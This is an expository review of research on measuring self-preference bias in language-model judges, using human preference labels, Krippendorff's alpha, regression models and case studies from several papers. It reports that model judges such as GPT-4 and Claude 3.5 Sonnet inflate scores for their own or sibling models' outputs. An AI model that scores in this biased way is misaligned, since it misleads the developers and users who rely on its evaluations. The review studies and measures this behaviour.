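# Human preference labels as the reference for measuring self-preference in language-model judges

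## Why measuring self-preference needs a measure of quality

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that writes answers to requests. Many requests have no single right answer (summarise this article, explain inflation to a child), so nobody can mark the results with an answer key. People can read and mark them, but that is slow and expensive. Developers and researchers therefore leave much of the marking to language models, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call this the de facto way to evaluate model outputs. However, the model doing the marking has often written some of the answers itself, and it tends to give those answers high marks. The answers may deserve them, so researchers usually check the marks against people's judgments, and the check is only as reliable as those judgments.

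### What a model judge does

A model judge is a language model used to score an output or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described both forms. A scoring judge receives one request and one answer and returns a number. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written out before the score. A choosing judge receives two unnamed answers to the same request and returns the better one, or a tie. Either prompt can also include a correct solution. In mathematics, GPT-4 marked wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

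Comparing answers in pairs takes many more judgments than scoring them one at a time as the number of models grows. With twenty models, each question requires 190 comparisons but only twenty single scores. Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes, though. Pairwise choices can also depend on which answer comes first. When the same team gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Researchers now commonly run each comparison in both orders and either average the results or count the pair as a tie if the verdicts differ.

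According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), choices are central to collecting the preference data that developers train models on, while single scores matter more for grading against a rubric, giving feedback to students and reward modelling, where models are trained to score higher. Judges also rank models on leaderboards and grade safety tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used Claude Opus 4.1 to test 16 leading models for four behaviours, one of which was a model's bias towards itself.

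A judge that overrates its own output can raise its developer's model on a leaderboard. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) warns that a reward model used in training may give higher scores to models similar to itself, and that the bias can grow when a model learns from feedback it generated.

### Self-preference and self-preference bias

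Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of other models, whether or not they deserve it. Self-preference bias is the part of this tendency that the quality of the outputs does not justify. Both terms describe a pattern in verdicts and do not imply that a model has a notion of itself, as Panickssery and colleagues state explicitly. Family bias is undue favour towards outputs of models from the same developer or series as the judge. Papers differ in how they separate family bias from self-preference bias. Pombal and colleagues count favour towards the family as self-preference bias, whereas the judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never score their own outputs, so the study can measure only favour towards the family.

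Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 80 times. Suppose also that somebody with perfect knowledge of quality has marked the same 100 pairs. The 80 is compatible with all of these cases:

| | Own answer really better | Judge picks own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judge, strong writer | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Biased judge, average writer | 50 | 80 | +30 |
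| Overly harsh judge, very strong writer | 90 | 80 | −10 |

The middle column does not distinguish the rows. In the extreme case, a model that is much stronger than its rival may correctly prefer its own answers 100% of the time (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*).

Even the totals don't show which of the judge's picks were wrong. In the top row, the judge's 80 picks for itself may not match the 80 wins it deserved. At worst they overlap on only 60 questions, in which case the judge has wrongly taken 20 wins for itself and wrongly given 20 away. Roytburg and colleagues call these errors "unearned credit" and "unrecognized merit", and show that the average bias is the first minus the second, which here is zero. To find the errors, a researcher needs a verdict on quality for each pair. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen,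 Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses such verdicts to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's answer was better, from harmful self-preference, where it was worse. The rate at which a judge picks itself includes both kinds.

The algebra is short. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as

P = σ(δ + b),

where δ is the true gap in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If every question had the same gap, a rate of 80% would mean δ + b ≈ 1.39. It could be all quality, all bias, or any split between them. More questions would pin down the sum more exactly and would never reveal the split. For that, δ has to come from somewhere else.

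The same paper has a real case of this. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave itself 52.3% of the wins. The Llama model, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen 50.0%. Set side by side, the two figures look like a slight bias on Qwen's part. But a panel of three other models gave Qwen 54.5%, and by that standard Qwen had slightly underrated itself. (The panel is a substitute for human labels, with problems of its own.)

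Scores have the same problem. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated judge whose score is 0.8 times the true quality, plus 0.25 if the output is its own. If both outputs have a true quality of 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40, and the gap of 0.25 is entirely bias. If the other output's quality is 0.8 instead, it scores 0.64, and the gap shrinks to 0.01 even though the bias is unchanged. If the judge's own output has a quality of 0.8 and the other 0.5, the gap is 0.49, and about half of that comes from the difference in quality.

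Measuring self-preference requires comparing the judge's scores with people's scores for other models' outputs as well as its own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that one judge may simply be more lenient than another. If a judge scores every model's outputs one point higher than people do, comparing only the scores for its own outputs would make this leniency look like self-preference.

For most biases, a researcher can avoid this problem by editing the text. To test for a bias towards length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. The padding added no information, so any judge that preferred the longer version was wrong. GPT-4 made this mistake 8.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each made it 91.3% of the time. Researchers have no such edit for authorship because, as the team noted, they cannot easily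 rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

### The early design and what it left open

Panickssery and colleagues ran the best-known early study of self-preference. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version) summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include summaries written by people. Each model then judged summaries in two tests. In the paired test, it chose the better of two unlabelled summaries, its own and one from another source. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option and averaged it over both orders of presentation. In the individual test, the model rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

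In the paired test, all three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. The team mainly wanted to explain this preference, so they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, and found that self-preference rose as recognition improved.

Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference in their abstract as a model scoring its own outputs higher "while human annotators consider them of equal quality". Their experiments collected no such human judgments, as Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) also note in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4 may have preferred its own summaries because they were better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that self-preference can be justified and that measuring the unjustified part would require ground-truth labels.

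They did offer some indirect evidence. For each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1. If both judges judged quality correctly, the sum would be exactly 1, since a win for one model is a loss for the other. This is suggestive, but I think readers would want more evidence.

A weak judge can push the sum above 1 without favouring itself. If GPT-4's summaries really are better than Llama 2's nine times in ten and GPT-4 judges accurately, it gives itself 0.9. If Llama 2 cannot tell the difference and chooses by position, its score for itself averages 0.5 over the two orders. The sum is then 1.4, although neither model is biased towards its own work. This scenario is plausible because Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4.

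Another of their tests does hold quality fixed. They labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name. The texts had not changed, so quality cannot explain the switch. But the result did not clearly recur on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2, and reacting to a stated name differs from favouring one's own unlabelled work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that on a task with no right answers, labels alone changed the scores, while self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told the source.

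### People's verdicts as the reference

A reference label is a verdict on quality that researchers use to check the judge's verdict. It supplies the missing δ. The label usually comes from people, but the kind of people varies a good deal.

Some labels come from the general public or from paid crowd workers. In an arena vote, a visitor to a site such as Chatbot Arena (now Arena) types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the one they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names. Chatbot Arena gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. Paid crowd work also continues. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data work platforms for tasks that include preference selection.

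Trained annotators instead follow written guidelines. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used an in-house team who scored each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness, and they removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had three domain experts sort 1,000 anonymous answers into groups of equal quality. Studies that compare judges with ordinary people's choices may therefore use a rather different standard from studies that use trained annotators' scores.

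When several people label the same item, researchers usually pool their labels by majority, mean or median. The choice can change the result, since scores of 5, 5 and 2 give a majority and a median of 5 but a mean of 4. None of these pooled labels shows that one rater disliked the answer.

To find out whether raters agree in the first place, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It can flatter. If two raters each call 90 answers in 100 "good", they will agree on about 82 of them even if they hand out their verdicts at random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

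α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the example, 82% agreement gives an alpha of about 0, and 90% gives about 0.45. If the raters had split their verdicts evenly between "good" and "bad", 90% agreement would give about 0.80. For numerical scores, alpha can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Fleiss' kappa, which some studies report, makes a similar correction for chance.

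Raw agreement and alpha can differ widely on the same data. In *Play Favorites*, all three annotators agreed 81% of the time, yet the average alpha was 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute this to skewed scores, because when nearly every answer gets a high mark, annotators will often agree by chance.

A judge that agrees with human labels can still be wrong, because the labels can be wrong in two ways. Label noise is random error that favours neither side, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Pooling more raters reduces it. Label bias is systematic error, such as a preference for long answers, and adding raters who share that preference only makes the wrong result look more certain. Suppose a judge's answers are better on 60 questions out of 100, and it correctly picks its own answer on those 60. If the rival's answers are longer and the raters, who reward length, favour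 the judge's answer only 45 times, the judge will appear to have a 15-point bias that it doesn't have. If the judge's answers are the longer ones, the raters' preference for length can hide a real bias. Wataoka and colleagues, who define self-preference bias by comparison with human choices, acknowledge that such a measure is not ideal when the ground truth is itself biased.

An example from Wataoka and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether the judge or the human label is wrong when they disagree. A Chatbot Arena user asked for a list of "the blue items" without further context. GPT-4 said it could not see the user's surroundings, listed some common blue things and asked for more detail. GPT-3.5 only gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, while GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own. The paper presents this as a typical case of self-preference bias, but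 the request did seem to refer to particular items, and a careful reader might well have preferred GPT-4's answer. The bias calculation treats the human label as correct, so it counts every such disagreement as the judge's error.

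## Studies that compare model judges with ordinary people's choices

Checking a model judge's self-preference against people's choices goes back to Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers from six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, to the 80 two-part questions of MT-bench, a test set they had built. Model judges and 58 people compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes, roughly 200 for each pair of models. The team then calculated each model's average win rate against the other five under the different judges, leaving out ties.

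"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers did not say whether the judges were biased towards their own answers, because the data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some other models. The last reason is the most serious, because if Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 also put GPT-4 well above its human win rate, then model judges in general favour something in GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4's rating of itself is not unusual.

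Most of the 58 people were graduate students, whom the team considered more skilled than crowd workers, so they didn't quite represent the general public either. When the researchers showed participants GPT-4 judgments that differed from their own, the participants found them reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

### Checking the judge vote by vote

Wataoka and colleagues used individual public votes instead of overall win rates, taken from 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues. Eight models that had written some of the answers served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six smaller open models. Each judge was given a question with two answers, wrote an explanation and then named a winner. The researchers took the probabilities the judge assigned to "A" and "B" when naming the winner, rescaled them to sum to 1, and averaged the resulting scores over both orders of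 the answers.

Their measure comes from research on fairness in automated decisions. A rule known as equal opportunity requires a program to recognise deserving cases equally often in every group, so that a hiring program, for instance, accepts the same share of qualified women as of qualified men. Here the deserving answers are the ones the voters preferred, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and everybody else's:

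Bias = P(judge picks own | human picks own) − P(judge picks other | human picks other).

A value of 0 means that the judge agrees with voters as often when they choose its answer as when they reject it. For GPT-4 the counts were these:

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter picked GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| Voter picked the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |

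GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 human votes in its favour (0.945) but with only 118 of the 278 votes against it (0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the largest among the eight models. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, two open chat models, had the next largest differences.

Comparing win rates, as Zheng's team did, gives a far smaller number from the same table. Voters picked GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of these pairs and GPT-4 picked it in 89.9%, an excess of 2.3 points. The excess is small because the 160 pairs in which GPT-4 chose its own answer against the voters largely cancel out against the 108 in which it rejected its own answer and voters preferred it. The 0.520 figure is high because GPT-4 overruled more than half of a small group of unfavourable votes, not because it inflated its own win rate by half. Random errors by voters also raise the figure, since they make up a larger share of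 the 278 losses than of the 1,960 wins.

Overall agreement with the human votes would not have revealed GPT-4's bias. GPT-4 agreed with 88.0% of the votes, but a program that always chose GPT-4's answer would have agreed with 87.6%, even though its bias on this measure would be 1, the maximum.

Three weak models, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, had negative bias values. Wataoka's team took this to mean that the models underrate their own answers, but they may just have been poor judges. A judge that picks at random agrees with half of the human votes for its answers and half of the votes against them, so its bias is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and chance could make the measured value slightly positive or negative. The paper's second measure does not use the votes. It is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer minus the rate at which it picks the other. The three models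 scored between −0.069 and 0.006, so they picked their own answers about 47% to 50% of the time, close to what random choice would give. A bias near zero is reassuring only if the judge also agrees with people fairly often.

GPT-3.5 better illustrates what the votes add. It scored 0.191 on the measure without votes, meaning it picked its own answer in about 60% of pairs. Once the researchers took the votes into account, its bias was close to zero.

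Despite their caveat about biased ground truth, Wataoka and colleagues kept this measure because they see model judges as replacements for human evaluators, and the systems under evaluation are meant to suit human preferences. If that is the goal, a judge that disagrees with the voters has failed, whatever the voters' reasons. If the goal is instead to identify the better answer, 0.520 measures the bias only to the extent that the voters could tell which answer was better.

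### Familiar text

The same paper offers an explanation for self-preference that has little to do with authorship. Judges may reward text that is predictable to them, and their own answers tend to be. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. All the judges whose perplexities the researchers could compute had lower perplexity, on average, on their own answers than on other models' answers.

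People may also prefer predictable text, perhaps because garbled answers are both surprising and bad. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a weak tendency of this kind among readers of short stories. The strongest correlation between perplexity and the readers' scores was −0.23, for how effective the story was. A judge's preference for low perplexity is therefore not a bias in itself, so Wataoka's team needed human votes for comparison. They grouped the arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the voters chose answer A within each group. Only the amount by which the judge's preference for low perplexity exceeds the voters' counts as bias.

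Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-7b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b all responded to perplexity more strongly than the voters did. So did several Llama models, which the researchers added as judges of other models' answers. Most judges also treated their own answers and other models' answers similarly when the difference in perplexity was the same, which suggests that they respond to familiarity rather than authorship.

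The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the analysis excludes the judge with by far the strongest bias. Oasst-pythia-12b also does not fit the theory well. It favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it, yet its measured self-preference bias was negative.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

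If judges like familiar text, they might also favour other models' writing over people's. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same five models then acted as buyers or researchers. They saw a human and a machine-written description of the same item, in both orders, and had to choose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy.

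Since both descriptions refer to the same item, a consistent preference for one kind already looks suspicious. But a description might be clearer or more informative, so the team also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. They recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, six for each set of items, and defined bias as the amount by which the models' rate of choosing machine-written descriptions exceeded the assistants' rate. The assistants saw only descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

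| Items | Machine writer | People chose machine text | Models chose machine text | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The product result is hard to dismiss. For papers and films, the excess is much smaller, and people also preferred GPT-4's text. An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), called the evidence of discrimination in the paper experiment inconclusive for that reason. The 2025 article treats the excess in that experiment as supporting evidence too.

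With six assistants per set, one person's unusual taste can shift the human rate noticeably. The assistants, unlike the models, could also say they had no preference. The 2024 version counted these answers in the total, which lowers the share of people choosing machine text, but it dropped the models' answers when they made no clear choice. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, 94 of 322 human answers favoured the machine text, or 29%, the same percentage as in the 2025 article. Excluding the answers that expressed no preference raises this to 34%. For GPT-4's paper abstracts, the same correction raises the human rate from 60% to 65%. The gap between models and people for products is still large after this correction, but a gap of 11 or 17 points is less secure.

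Laurito's team argues that people's choices set "a plausible upper limit on genuine quality signals" because people should also notice if machine prose really indicated a better product. That seems reasonable for shopping, although the team allowed in the 2024 version that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice things people miss. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that some of the gap could come from real differences in polish, especially if amateurs wrote the human texts, and asked for more diverse human evaluators. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that professionals often write product descriptions and that researchers take great care over abstracts. They agreed that the evaluators should be more diverse, and acknowledged that their conclusion depends on treating the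 research assistants' opinions as the ground truth.

These results do not show that a model favours its *own* text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing the public data, 21,828 valid choices, and its counts reproduce every published value. The same five models served as writers and judges, so Żatuchin could estimate how much the judges as a group liked each writer's text and how strongly each judge favoured machine text in general. After accounting for both, he estimated self-preference at 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, so a large effect is unlikely, at least for these models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he declares that the question bears on his business.

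In a study that compares a judge's own writing with a person's, the judge may pick its own text more often than human raters do. If so, the excess combines self-preference bias with preferences that the judge shares with other models. Human raters alone can't separate the two, so the researcher also needs other models, both as writers and as judges.

### Different readers, different baselines

Comparisons using text from newer models support the same conclusion, though less clearly than their summaries suggest. Tutone's team took 100 human-written stories from a Reddit forum and 100 stories by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models. Without knowing who or what had written each story, 115 volunteers and one model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored them from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. The volunteers' scores for the two sets differed significantly on only two qualities, authenticity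 and elaboration, and the machine stories scored higher on both. Llama scored the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven. Llama had written none of the stories, so this looks more like the shared taste in Laurito's data than self-preference, which is what Tutone and colleagues call it.

Counting significant results exaggerates the contrast between Llama and the volunteers. On overall creativity, the volunteers rated the machine stories 0.11 points higher and Llama rated them 0.10 higher. Llama's difference was significant because its scores hardly varied, with every machine story getting a 5. The volunteers disagreed much more, and each story received only about two ratings from them. Llama's gap was still larger on nine of the eleven qualities, including novelty (0.70 points, against 0.15 for the volunteers).

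Translation may also have made the human baseline less reliable. Of the 115 volunteers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the site offered every story in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian saw a model's wording, which could have hidden differences in style that were visible in the original.

A large study by Haverals and Martin (2025), *The human-authorship halo*, found the opposite pattern. It used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each of the 30 styles, and people and 13 models chose the passage that better matched the style. Without author labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and models chose it 49.4% of the time. By Laurito's definition, the models had a bias of about 6 points against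 machine text. However, a reader can check a passage against a named style but has little basis for choosing between two advertisements for the same product, so a bias measured on one kind of choice may not carry over to another.

The result also depends on which people do the choosing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 516 college-educated general readers and 28 readers with graduate-level training in creative writing to choose between excerpts by expert writers and by models. When the models had received only instructions and examples, the odds ratio for writing quality was 1.82 among the general readers and 0.13 among the trained readers, where 1 means no preference and higher values favour the models. A judge that chose the model's excerpt half the time would seem biased towards models when compared with the trained readers, but biased against them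 when compared with the general readers.

A model judge can look very biased when compared with expert readers. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen model judging overall usefulness gave those reviews an Elo score of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. Elo scores summarise wins and losses, and on the usual scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With a gap of 2,180 points, the judge would almost never choose the human review.

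Other human baselines are too small to support much of a conclusion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applied the same definition of bias to formatting, using 30 pairs of answers, each with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings and lists. Four of five model judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. But the human choices came from only the first author and one volunteer, and the 95% interval around their combined rate was about 13 points either way, only slightly less than the smallest gap. The two also agreed on just 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. If people have no common preference, any judge with a consistent one will differ from them, and that difference alone cannot show that the judge is wrong.

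## Studies that compare model judges with trained annotators' scores

Trained annotators follow written guidelines that explain what a high score should mean, whereas Arena voters and volunteers judge by whatever standard they like. Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used scores from their trained annotators to estimate how much nine model judges favour their own outputs and those of other models in their families.

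### The regression

The team fitted a linear regression, a formula that adds up the contributions of several factors and sets their sizes to match the data as closely as possible. For one judge scoring one output on one quality, it is:

judge's score = α + δ + βS + γ·own + λ·family + η + error

S is the mean human score for the same output. The constant α is a baseline common to all judges, and δ is the judge's leniency, the amount it adds to every output's score regardless of who wrote it. The coefficient β is the judge's sensitivity to quality. At β = 1, the judge's score rises by one point for each extra point from the annotators, and at β = 0 it doesn't depend on their scores. The self term γ applies only when the judge wrote the output, and the family term λ only when a sibling model did, so favour towards siblings doesn't count as self-preference. The term η accounts for judges being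 stricter than people on one quality and more lenient on another.

The team's simulated judge, which gave its own output 0.65 and an equally good rival's 0.40, has β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and no leniency. Adding a leniency of 0.1 raises the scores to 0.75 and 0.50, but the gap, and so the estimate of γ, stays at 0.25. In effect, the regression estimates how a judge's scores usually relate to the annotators' from the other models' outputs, then measures how far the judge's scores for its own outputs exceed what that relationship predicts.

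### How good the human scores were

The 596 prompts came from question-answering and summarisation collections, including Chatbot Arena, MT-bench and the two news collections that Panickssery's team had used. Spiliopoulou's team left out harmful requests and very subjective ones, such as requests for a joke. Nine models (three Claude, two GPT, two Llama 3 and two Mistral) answered every prompt in November 2024, producing 5,364 outputs, and then judged the outputs. Three annotators also scored each output, and the team averaged their scores. The annotators and the model judges rated the same six qualities on the same scales.

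A separate, more expert group checked the annotators by giving each of 210 randomly chosen outputs three scores. An annotator's score counted as accurate if it fell within the range from the lowest to the highest expert score. This rule is generous, because if the experts gave an output 3, 4 and 5, three of the five possible scores would count as accurate. Average accuracy was 91%, but the correlation between the two groups' average scores was only 0.33.

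| Quality | All three annotators agree | Alpha | Within expert range | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 84% | 0.56 |
| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 | 87% | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 | 92% | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 83% | 0.15 | 92% | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 95% | 0.12 |
| Logical robustness (sound reasoning) | 87% | 0.14 | 95% | 0.23 |
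| Average | 81% | 0.28 | 91% | 0.33 |

Helpfulness and completeness have the lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha, again because of chance agreement. Three annotators who each gave the top mark to a random 93% of outputs would all agree on about 80% of them. On helpfulness and completeness, the annotators spread their marks more widely, so they disagreed more often, but less of their agreement would be expected by chance.

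Alpha can also be lower despite higher raw agreement when most marks are low. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark models' short medical answers as correct or incorrect. On average, two physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Alpha was still slightly lower for the small model's answers, at 0.60 against 0.64.

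A low alpha on conciseness or faithfulness could mean that the annotators couldn't tell good outputs from bad, or that the outputs hardly differed. The agreement figures don't show which. If the outputs hardly differed, the low alpha isn't a problem for the regression, because a judge that gives very different scores to equally concise outputs is biased. If the annotators couldn't tell good outputs from bad, S is mostly noise on four of the six qualities, and the regression corrects for much less than it seems to.

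### Small biases in close contests

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found positive self-preference bias in GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and a clear negative bias in Llama 3 8B. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, raised the scores of both older Claude models. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family bias.

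The biases are small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lie between 0.90 and 1. That is roughly a tenth of one step on a five-point scale. But the leading models' scores were so close that a bias of this size could change their order. If GPT-4o's outputs were better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 0.01, and Claude as judge added 0.02 to its own score, Claude would come out ahead by 0.01.

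The effects are small, so their statistical significance needs careful interpretation. The team called a bias significant if its 90% confidence interval excluded zero, a rule under which nine unbiased judges would produce about one significant result on average. The standard errors also appear to treat a judge's six scores for the same output as independent, which they probably aren't, so the intervals may be too narrow. I would put more weight on the pattern (both GPT models, and siblings in both the GPT and Claude families) than on any single judge's interval.

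The averages also hide differences between criteria. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs most on logical correctness, and Mistral Large did so on faithfulness. Llama 3 8B's negative bias was much larger on faithfulness than on the other criteria. The annotators saw hardly any difference in faithfulness between the models, but the Llama judges marked their own outputs down. This looks more like a problem with how they applied one criterion than a general tendency to underrate their own outputs.

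Most judges also showed more bias on open-ended questions than on summarisation, the only task in Panickssery's study. The summarisation data are older, and the team suspects that some models were trained on them and learned which summaries people prefer. They couldn't test this because they didn't have access to the models' training data.

A repeat of the analysis used less specialised raters. HELM-Instruct, an existing dataset, has crowdworkers' scores for four older models, two of which, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, also acted as judges. Both had positive bias, and GPT-4's was slightly larger. The general result was therefore the same with trained annotators and crowdworkers, though the crowdworker analysis used different models and only two judges.

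### Do the estimates survive other assumptions?

Judges gave longer outputs higher scores, but the link practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores, and adding length to the formula left the biases almost unchanged. The annotators' scores presumably rose with length too, either because longer outputs were better or because annotators and judges shared a bias toward length, which the regression can't detect.

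Changing the form of the regression also made little difference. A linear regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not match how people use the scale. The team therefore tried ordered logistic regression, which uses only the order of the scores, and a version in which the judge's scores could follow the human scores along a curve. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed a positive bias.

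When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the outputs of the weakest models, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the self-preference estimates shrank slightly, though those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed significant. They attribute the drop to a narrower range of quality, which leaves judges less room to score their own outputs differently. The drop could also reflect error in the human scores. Noisy human scores capture only part of the gap between strong and weak models, so a strong judge whose scores reflect the rest of the gap will appear to favour itself. Removing the weak models would shrink that error too. The researchers acknowledge that variability among annotators can inflate their estimates in this way.

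Another check replaced the annotators with models. The researchers set aside one family at a time, dropped its outputs, and used its judges' average scores as the reference for the other families' scores. The results were similar. This check is useful because the regression has no term for the model that wrote the text. If every judge scores GPT-4o's prose higher than people do, as the shared preference for machine-written text in Laurito's data might suggest, GPT-4o's γ will be positive even if GPT-4o favors its own prose no more than the other judges do. When outside judges provide the reference, S already includes any preference common to all judges, so γ should fall. It mostly did not, which suggests that the effect is more specific to the judge. But two sets of reference scores that both bunch near the top of the scale would also give similar results if neither corrected for much.

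The regression also assumes that people and judges share any bias other than self-preference. Spiliopoulou's team describes how this assumption could fail if a judge had a strong bias toward long outputs that the annotators lacked, but wrote short outputs itself. The length bias would lower the judge's scores for its own outputs, so the regression might detect no self-preference even if the judge was inflating those scores.

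The assumption about length failed in a newer dataset. Trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages for *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the twelve model judges favoured the longer response more often than the annotators did.

### When people and models use the scale differently

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had used a simpler measure in *Pride and Prejudice*. They subtracted the true score, which ideally comes from people, from the model's score for its own output, then averaged the differences over outputs. This measure does not account for leniency or sensitivity, so it works only if people and models use the scale in the same way. Spiliopoulou's team wanted to avoid that assumption.

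Xu's team studied self-refinement, in which a model criticises its own output and rewrites it, over and over. For translations, the scoring took off one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. Human scoring was too expensive for most of the study, so the researchers used BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation, and stretched its scores to match the distribution of human ones. One graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations per model from before the first rewrite and 50 from after the tenth:

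| Judge of its own translations | Bias before rewriting | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

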